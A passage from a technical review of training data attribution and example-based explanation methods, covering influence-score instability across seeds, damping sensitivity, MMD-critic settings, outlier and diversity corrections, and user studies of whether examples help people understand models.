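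The researchers conclude that the network is fragile and that the influence scores describe it correctly before and after the change. This is plausible because influence functions are usually accurate for a retrained final layer, but the researchers did not check by removing training images. If they are right, the network's predictions for two photographs that look identical depend on different training images. A list of the influential images for one photograph would then be a poor explanation of how the network treats similar ones.

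### A different training run

Retraining a network with a different random seed changes its starting values and the order of the data. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared influence scores for 200 test examples across pairs of networks trained this way, and found that the scores were very sensitive to starting values, data order and batch size.

The actual effect of removing an example also varies. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat the outcome of training as a draw from a distribution. Let $P_D$ be the distribution of the query's loss over random seeds after training on dataset $D$. The distributional influence of example $z$ is

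$$\Delta\big(P_D,\;P_{D\setminus z}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ measures the difference between the distributions with and without $z$. It can be the difference between their means, the increase in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is an optimal transport distance like the one in SPOT.

For example, suppose that the post office trains five networks with the mislabelled 7 and five without it, all with different seeds, and records the loss on the envelope:

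| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the image | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Without it | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Change | +0.19 | −0.38 | −0.31 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

Removing the image lowers the loss by 0.10 on average, but raises it in two of the five pairs. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt2\approx0.28$. Reducing the standard error of the average difference to half the effect then takes 32 pairs, or 3,200 for an example with an average effect of 0.01.

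Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They followed examples through training to predict leave-one-out effects. The correlation between their predictions and the results from individual retrained networks was close to zero, but it approached 90% when they compared averages over hundreds of seeds. Noise alone can therefore produce a low correlation, but the methods that failed tests on larger networks may still have been inaccurate.

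Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise for every pair of training and test images in small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained a two-layer convolutional network with ten seeds, with and without each training image, and saved five checkpoints per run. The table gives average p-values. A low p-value means an effect can be distinguished from the noise.

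| Data and source of randomness | Actual leave-one-out effect | Influence functions | Gradient similarity (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, starting values | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, data order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, starting values | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, data order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5, so the average of 0.692 suggests that these values are better for comparing settings than as exact probabilities. The models' starting values caused more noise than the data order, and larger models were noisier. When only the data order varied on MNIST, the average for the actual effect rose from 0.025 to 0.370 with a third layer, and to 0.786 with a vision transformer.

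Normalised gradient similarity was far more stable than the effect it is supposed to estimate, so stability alone is weak evidence for a method. Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident. On MNIST with varying starting values, no method's average scores correlated with the average actual effects, but ten seeds may have been too few, given that Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed hundreds.

Nguyen and colleagues found rare pairs of images whose attributions had little noise, and they recommend trusting only those attributions. The actual effects and most of the estimates tended to be stable for the same pairs, so a developer could look for them by repeating the estimates, without retraining for every removal.

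### What averaging over seeds repairs

An average over enough seeds shows how much the mislabelled 7 usually affects networks of this kind, but not why the network now in use misread the envelope.

Looking only at average predictions can also miss an effect. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between seeds. They also ranked random subsets of the training data by their effect on the mean and by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only 8% for the concrete data and 11% for MNIST, about what chance would give. The data that most affect the average prediction may therefore not be the data that most affect its reproducibility.

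Some instability comes from the calculation rather than the network. For example, LiSSA samples the training data at random, so it can return different scores for the same network and query. More sampling brings the estimate closer to the one correct value. The estimate is unstable if the list of examples changes when the calculation is repeated without retraining. If the list changes only after retraining, the networks may depend on different examples.

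*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested whether the direction of gradients could pick out the relevant attempts in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The score for one trained model was 0.624, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.526 on newly generated attempts, which was not clearly better than chance. The model had not changed, so the first result did not show a dependable property of it. More encouragingly, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which ranks training samples by their effect on components inside language models, reports highly consistent rankings across seeds.

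Grouping examples makes the results slightly more stable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) traces models of tabular data to the synthetic tasks used in their training. Its measure of how stable influence is across seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for single tasks and 0.91 for groups of tasks with the same kind of source. *f-INE* (2025) accounts for the noise by treating influence as a hypothesis test. Across three seeds, its scores varied 64% less relative to their average size than those of LESS.

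None of this removes an error that is the same in every run, such as the one from a badly chosen damping constant.

### Damping and projection size

In the two-pixel example, whether one 7 helps or harms the prediction for the other depends on the damping constant $\lambda$:

| Damping $\lambda$ | $x_q^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}x$ | Role of the training image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | Harmful |
| 0.01 | −1.8 | Harmful |
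| 0.02 | 0.5 | Helpful |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | Helpful |

The same image changes from harmful to helpful even though the network, the data and the query stay the same. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that hyperparameters have large effects in practice. Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions calculated with conjugate gradients. The best settings also differed between datasets and models. For example, parameters from the fifth epoch worked best for a small network on MNIST but poorly for a ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR-10.

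The effect of one setting can also depend on another. Earlier work on TRAK had found that keeping more numbers per gradient could make its scores worse, even though longer vectors preserve more information. Wang and colleagues explain that longer vectors also bring the curvature matrix closer to having no inverse, and that TRAK uses no damping by default. With 8,192 numbers per gradient, TRAK did badly with little damping, but longer vectors gave better results once they tuned the damping.

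Most users can't afford the retraining that tuning by LDS requires, so Wang and colleagues propose a substitute that uses only the trained model. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's output for a query and $F$ the empirical Fisher matrix. They define

$$t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,g,\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}}$$

The value of $\xi$ is low when a few flat directions that contain little of the query's gradient dominate the calculation, and it approaches 1 with very heavy damping. The rule is to pick the damping that brings the average $\xi$ over a set of queries closest to 0.5. In six settings, this generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and often close to the best possible. The 0.5 threshold comes from experience, not a proof, but 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

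### Different attribution methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods for ranking training documents, across five tasks and seven language models with up to eight billion parameters. The methods use gradients, the model's internal representations, separate text-embedding models or word overlap.

Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. This pattern was similar across the seven models. The comparison involved no retraining, so it does not show which method is right. Some disagreement is expected because a method that counts shared words does not estimate a causal effect.

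Schoenegger and Roth argue that two methods with a low rank correlation may still agree on which of two documents matters more. For each query, they fitted a rule that uses one method's scores to predict which of two documents the other method ranks higher. The rule's accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Within families, it was high even for some pairs of gradient methods with negligible rank correlation.

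That does not make those methods interchangeable. The rule can use either sign for each query, so it treats a reversed ranking as perfectly predictable. If two methods agree completely on half of the queries and give opposite rankings for the other half, the rule is right every time even though their average rank correlation is zero. If the order is often reversed, we would expect high accuracy with a negligible correlation, and a user would mistake harmful documents for helpful ones.

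Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method that supports the claim they want to make, even when other methods don't support it. For instance, a developer in a dispute with a publisher could try several methods and report only the one that ranks the publisher's articles low. Both sides could guard against this by agreeing on the method and its settings before anyone sees the scores.

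### MMD-critic's settings

MMD-critic avoids the problems that come from the query and, with a kernel on raw pixels, those that come from the training run. But its selection does depend on what the user counts as similar. For the seven points on a line, the kernel was $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$ with a width $\sigma$ of 1. Other widths give these selections:

| Width $\sigma$ | First three prototypes | First criticism after two prototypes |
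|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All choices tie | All choices tie |
| 1 | 1, 10, 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10, 1, 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 9, 1, 11 | 0 |

Tripling the width hardly matters, because the three clusters remain separate. But at a width of 10, the similarity between 11 and 20 is 0.67, so the isolated point no longer looks isolated. The first criticism is now the point 0, an ordinary member of its cluster, because the prototypes over-represent the region around it.

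The criticisms also depend on the number of prototypes. At a width of 10, adding a third prototype changes the first criticism from point 0 to point 10, and point 20 then has the smallest witness value of the four remaining points.

The embedding can affect the selection just as strongly. Suppose a network layer maps every value above 11 to 11. The points 11 and 20 then have the same embedding, so MMD-critic cannot distinguish between them when selecting prototypes or criticisms.

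Kim and colleagues left studying the effect of the kernel to future work. In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of slides about their paper, Jitkrittum (2017) also asks how much the results depend on the image embeddings. The nearest-prototype test alone is not enough to measure this, because two different sets of prototypes can classify equally well. A direct check is to repeat the selection with half and twice the kernel width, and with embeddings from a neighbouring layer, and see which examples remain.

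## Whether the examples help people understand a model

A list of examples can be accurate and stable but still useless to its reader. After reading it, a post office clerk should know something about the network, such as which envelopes it is likely to misread next. Researchers have run few experiments with people to test whether this happens.

### The pilot study of MMD-critic

Kim and colleagues call a method interpretable if a person can predict its results correctly and quickly. They tested MMD-critic by this standard with photographs of animals from ImageNet. Each question showed groups of photographs for six types of one animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes for the fox, and a new photograph of one of the types. Participants had to say which type it was.

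Four men took part and answered 21 questions each. The first three were for practice, which leaves 72 scored answers, or about 18 for each of the four conditions:

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |
| All images (100 per species) | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |

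The first three conditions used the same number of images, so adding criticisms meant showing fewer prototypes. Participants said they preferred prototypes with criticisms to random images and to all images. One said the criticisms made it easier to find a group's defining features in the prototypes.

A study with four participants can detect a very large effect, but not a moderate one. The difference of 12.5 percentage points between the first two conditions amounts to about two answers. Even if the answers were independent, its standard error would be about 13 points, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether criticisms help. Participants did take 20 seconds longer per question with criticisms. The advantage over random images is 32.5 points, with a standard error of about 14, which is better evidence that careful selection helps. But answers from the same person are not independent,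 so the true uncertainty may be larger. The number of participants is also slightly unclear, because a chart in Jitkrittum's slides gives it as three.

Participants also had to identify the animal's actual category, not predict a classifier's answer, so someone could answer every question correctly without learning which photographs a classifier gets wrong. The recipe experiment with the Bayesian Case Model had the same limitation, although its 24 participants make its result more reliable.

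One reviewer of Kim and colleagues' paper wrote that choosing criticisms looks like finding outliers, yet the paper compares MMD-critic only with methods for choosing prototypes. Another pointed out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. The random condition does not settle this, because it replaced the prototypes too. A fifth condition that combined prototypes with a few random images would have separated the benefit of MMD-critic's choices from the benefit of seeing more variety, and a sixth could have used the output of an ordinary outlier detector. Kim and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and planned a larger one.

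### Larger studies of examples as explanations

In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) tested examples on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Some users saw normative explanations, which show training drawings of the object they had been asked to draw. Others saw comparative explanations, which show similar drawings of other objects.

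When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinions. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. If so, the comparative examples may have been more informative, even though they were less popular. People who think more highly of the network after seeing it fail do not necessarily understand it better.

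An experiment in *Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Soloviev and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to testing whether people understand a model. Unlike in the task with animal photographs, participants had to predict a model's output, in this case that of an ensemble of decision trees. They did this better with prototypes than with Shapley values, which here divide a prediction among the input features. The researchers used the trees themselves to measure similarity between data points, so the prototypes reflected how the model grouped the data. The result supports prototypes chosen this way, but it does not show that criticisms help or that prototypes chosen from raw inputs would work as well.

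In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations of all kinds on people. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but the effects were mixed when researchers measured understanding with a task, such as predicting the model's output.

An explanation that people like can even do harm. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a language model's answers were right. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. They rated the model's own reasoning as helpful in only 56.5% of responses, less often than any other kind of explanation. They gave the highest ratings to supporting arguments written afterwards, independently of how the model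 reached its answer. When explanations gave both sides, people found them helpful in 72.4% of responses, and in those cases they judged answers most accurately and had the lowest rate of false trust. None of these explanations consisted of training examples, but the result is a reason to distrust any study of examples that only asks people whether the examples were useful.

### Studies that show people influential examples

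In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues showed people training examples ranked by influence functions. The task was to manage water pipes with the help of a neural network that predicts which pipes will fail. The data covered 9,062 real pipes, and the researchers trained one network with 90% accuracy and another with 55%.

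For each prediction, participants could see the ten training pipes at the top of the influence ranking, the ten at the bottom, or both. A chart showed each pipe as a line across axes for age, length, diameter and past failures, with the pipe whose prediction was being explained in red. Seeing training pipes raised participants' trust in the prediction only when the pipes came from the top of the ranking and the accurate network made the prediction. Participants' skin conductance and blood flow also varied with their trust.

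The examples did not raise trust in the bad network, which is encouraging. But the study was designed to measure trust, not whether people could tell right predictions from wrong ones. Even the accurate network gets one prediction in ten wrong, and it would be a mistake for people to trust those wrong predictions more.

The comparison between the top and the bottom of the ranking is also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues describe the two sets as the training pipes most and least similar to the one in question, but influence does not measure similarity. If the ranking kept the sign of the scores, the bottom ten would be strongly influential pipes that pushed the prediction the other way. Participants may have trusted the top ten because those pipes looked like the one in question. If so, a nearest-neighbour search might have worked equally well, but the study did not test one.

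No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown people the influential training examples behind a prediction and measured whether they could anticipate or correct the model's errors. The nearest recent work concerns sources that a language model looks up while answering. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that naming such sources increased trust more than other explanations did, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored the sources when the question was subjective, and their trust did not always match the quality of the answer. Some also dismissed explanations when they felt sure of their own knowledge. A looked-up source is easier to check than a training example because the reader can see whether it supports the answer, whereas a training example may have affected the answer without mentioning its subject.

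In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning, in areas such as health care and human resources, about what they would want from such a tool. None had heard of training data attribution. People who only used a system generally had little interest in its training data, or no time to look at it. Developers cared a great deal about it, because they spend much of their time fixing data.

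The researchers then gave 31 developers a mock-up of a debugging tool and a model's wrong prediction about either a bird's species or someone's credit. The developers chose which information would help them most. They could see the training examples whose removal, relabelling or extra weight would have the largest effect, choose between three measures of that effect, and ask for one to ten examples.

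Participants showed a clear preference only about the number of examples. Most wanted ten, the maximum offered, so some might have wanted more. They did not significantly prefer removal to the other two actions, or the loss to the other measures. Their choices depended on what they suspected had gone wrong. For example, someone who suspects a wrong label wants to know the effect of correcting it, which the ordinary influence score does not estimate. The survey did not test whether ten examples helped anyone find the cause of an error.

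### The same outliers on every list

An influence ranking can be a poor explanation even if retraining would fully confirm it, because unusual training examples with a high loss tend to affect many predictions. Barshan and colleagues call this a global effect and designed their relative scores, RelatIF, to reduce it.

They ask which training example could change the query's loss most if reweighting it may move the model's parameters by at most a distance $\delta$. Changing the weight of $z$ by $\varepsilon$ moves the parameters by about $|\varepsilon|\,\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\rVert$, so the limit allows a smaller change in weight for an example that moves them a lot. Multiplying the largest allowed change by the size of the influence score gives

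$$\delta\,\frac{|\mathcal I(z,q)|}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\rVert}$$

Since $\delta$ is the same for every example, it does not affect the ranking. The other version instead limits the expected squared change in the model's losses, which means dividing by the square root of the self-influence.

Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. An outlier shifts the parameters by 10 per unit of weight, at 60 degrees to this gradient, and a typical example shifts them by 2, along the gradient. The influence scores are 5 and 2 in size, so the outlier ranks first. The first relative score divides each of these by the length of the shift, which gives 0.5 and 1, so the typical example ranks first. In effect, this relative score measures only how closely the direction of the shift matches the query's gradient.

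Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 MNIST test images, using logistic regression. For 100 random test images, they also removed the image ranked first and retrained the model with the same random seed:

| Method | Different images ranked first | Their mean probability under the model | Change in query loss after removal | Change in parameters after removal |
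|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 2,704 | 0.168 | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| Relative score, limited parameter change | 8,582 | 0.929 | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
| Relative score, limited loss change | 8,776 | 0.938 | 0.0086 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour | – | – | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

The images picked by the relative scores changed the query's loss about four-fifths as much, but changed the parameters only about a tenth as much. The standard errors for the query's loss are around 0.0025, so the slightly smaller effect on the loss could be due to chance. On this task, the relative scores pick examples that are much more specific to the query and have only a little less causal effect.

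For example, a network that guesses the language of a surname correctly identified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The top training examples by ordinary influence included "Tokovoi", "Nasikan" and "Bakai", all Russian names that the network had misread as Japanese. The top examples by relative influence included "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and "Haryukov", which all end in "kov", like the query.

The second list is easy to read, but a search for similar spellings might return much the same names without influence functions. For images, Barshan and colleagues measured the overlap between the examples selected by relative influence and those found by a nearest-neighbour search on pixels. The overlap was 26% to 35% for the logistic regression on MNIST, but only 2.6% to 5.6% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The relative scores therefore contain information that pixel distance does not, at least for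 the network.

Barshan and colleagues argue that relative influence gives users more intuitive explanations, which they can use to confirm or reject a prediction. They did not test this on people, and they say that doing so would take a large user study.

### Examples that repeat each other

Near-copies can also take up the few places on a list. If the post office had scanned the mislabelled 7 five times, the five copies would have equal influence and could fill the top five places. The clerk would learn nothing more from all five than from one, except the number of copies, which would be useful to know.

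*DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) adds a reward for diversity to influence scores, much as MMD-critic does for its criticisms. The researchers showed ten people the top five clothing images selected by DIVINE, by influence functions and by a method based on Shapley values. All ten picked DIVINE's images as the most diverse. This confirms that people can see the diversity that the method rewards, but not that this diversity helps them understand the classifier.

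Diversity alone can make the first problem worse, because an outlier differs from everything else on the list. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, therefore also reward similarity to the query. From the examples with the largest influence scores, AIDE greedily picks a set $E$ that maximises

$$\sum_{z\in E}\big(\alpha\,|\mathcal I(z,q)|+\beta\,P(z,q)\big)+\gamma\,D(E)$$

Here $P$ is the similarity between the embeddings of $z$ and the query, and $D$ is 1 minus the average similarity between the selected examples. Unlike RelatIF, this method does not reduce the influence score of an outlier. Nematov and colleagues consider that an advantage when the query is itself an outlier, because another outlier may then be the most helpful comparison. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have no natural values, so the researchers set them by trial and error for each task. The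 resulting list does not rank examples by causal effect, so a user who wants to know which example's removal would matter most still needs the influence scores.

### Why harmful examples are hard to read

Someone who reads that a training example "harmed" a prediction may assume that it is a bad example. Often it is a perfectly good example of the other class. For a model with two classes and the loss $-\ln p$, Nematov and colleagues prove that an example's harm to one label equals its help to the opposite label, multiplied by

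$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first label. For the difficult envelope, $p$ is 0.48 and the factor is 1.08, so an example that harms the answer "7" helps the answer "1" by almost the same amount. If the network gave "7" a probability of 0.98, the factor would be 0.02. A large harmful score therefore means that the example strongly supports the other answer, that the model is confident in the wrong answer, or both.

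The label on the training example adds another complication, because an example can help or harm a query whether or not the two labels match. AIDE sorts examples into four lists so that people do not have to work this out themselves. For the envelope, whose correct label is 7, the lists might contain images like these:

| | Labelled 7 | Labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | A 7 with a short top bar | A plain upright stroke, which teaches the network that 1s have no bar |
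| Harmful | A 7 with a very long bar, which teaches the network to expect one | The 7 with a short bar that a clerk mislabelled |

Without the four headings, a clerk would probably misread the top right and bottom left images. The dog images that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish belong in the top right. Poché and colleagues describe a related problem with similar examples, which are meant to reassure people but can confuse them if the model's predictions for the example and the query differ.

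Nematov and colleagues suggest showing only the two helpful lists when the prediction is right and all four when it is wrong, because comparing all four may reveal a misleading feature. In a well-known case, a classifier of huskies and wolves relied on snow in the background, which was common in the pictures of wolves. Snow would then appear in the helpful pictures of wolves but not in the helpful pictures of huskies. This procedure is demanding, because the user has to compare four sets of images and notice what is missing from one of them.

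### Choosing a short list for a language model

All these problems are worse for language models, whose training examples can be long documents. Nobody will read a thousand of them, so the choice of the few to show matters as much as the scores. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, a study from January 2026, propose a way to evaluate that choice without retraining. Their selection relevance score measures how well a set of examples can jointly reproduce the query's gradient:

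$$\xi=\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert g-At\rVert^2}$$

Here $g$ is the query's gradient, the columns of $A$ are the gradients of the selected examples, and $t$ contains their weights. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so that they show each example's share in the explanation. The researchers report the score in decibels, as $10\log_{10}\xi$. At 0 dB, the examples reproduce the gradient no better than a vector of zeros would. At 20 dB, the squared error is a hundredth of the squared length of the gradient. Adding a second copy of an example does not raise the score, because the set can't reproduce anything it couldn't before.

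They fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and explained 1,000 queries with sets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples, chosen from about 86,600. Two methods ranked the examples by their gradients: LESS, and DataInf, which approximates influence functions. The text-search formula BM25 provided a third ranking. The table gives average scores in decibels for sets of ten, with both gradient methods in the middle column:

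| How the ten examples were chosen | Gradient methods | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | −22.9 and −22.3 | 22.2 |
| AIDE | −20.7 and −20.4 | 22.1 |
| DIVINE | −17.3 and −19.6 | 23.8 |
| Ranking and coverage combined equally | −20.3 and −20.2 | 30.0 |
| At random | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Bottom of the ranking | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The fourth row shows Schoenegger and Roth's own strategy. It starts with the 100 highest-ranked examples and greedily picks ones that are influential and cover the rest of the 100 well. It measures coverage the same way as SPOT and k-medoids. In one case, the plain top five contained several documents with nearly identical prompts, and the new strategy kept only one or two of them.

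Coverage improved both kinds of ranking, but for the gradient methods the gain was tiny compared with the gap between them and random selection. With these methods, the ten most influential examples did far worse than ten random ones, and the ten least influential did best. The least influential also did best when the researchers combined the results for all four set sizes. Schoenegger and Roth explain that removing these examples is least likely to change the model's answer, which makes them suitable for an explanation meant to support that answer.

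The score penalizes long gradients, which suggests a less interesting explanation. If a set contains a single example, its weight has to be 1. An example whose gradient points in exactly the right direction but is ten times too long then has a squared error of 81, or a score of −19 dB. An example with a gradient of zero scores 0 dB, although it contributes nothing. Influential examples often have large gradients, and the weights cannot shrink them all at once because the weights have to add up to 1. We would expect scores of about −0.1 dB, like those at the bottom of the ranking, from a set that reproduces almost nothing.

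Schoenegger and Roth's own validation also gives little support for comparing negative scores. They trained each model for one step on the selected examples and checked whether this made its original answer more likely than a step on random examples did. The correlation between this result and the relevance score was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above 0 dB. Below 0 dB, the score was essentially unrelated to the effect of training, and every strategy based on the gradient methods had an average score in that range.

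The high scores for BM25 are therefore more informative than the order of the low ones. Documents that share many words with a query tend to have gradients that can reproduce the query's, and training on sets of such documents tends to make the original answer more likely. This does not show that the documents caused the answer. Schoenegger and Roth note that the model may already have learned their content from other examples, in which case the documents had little or no influence during training. They also did not show the sets to anyone, and they leave it to future studies to test whether people understand a model better after reading ten well-chosen documents.
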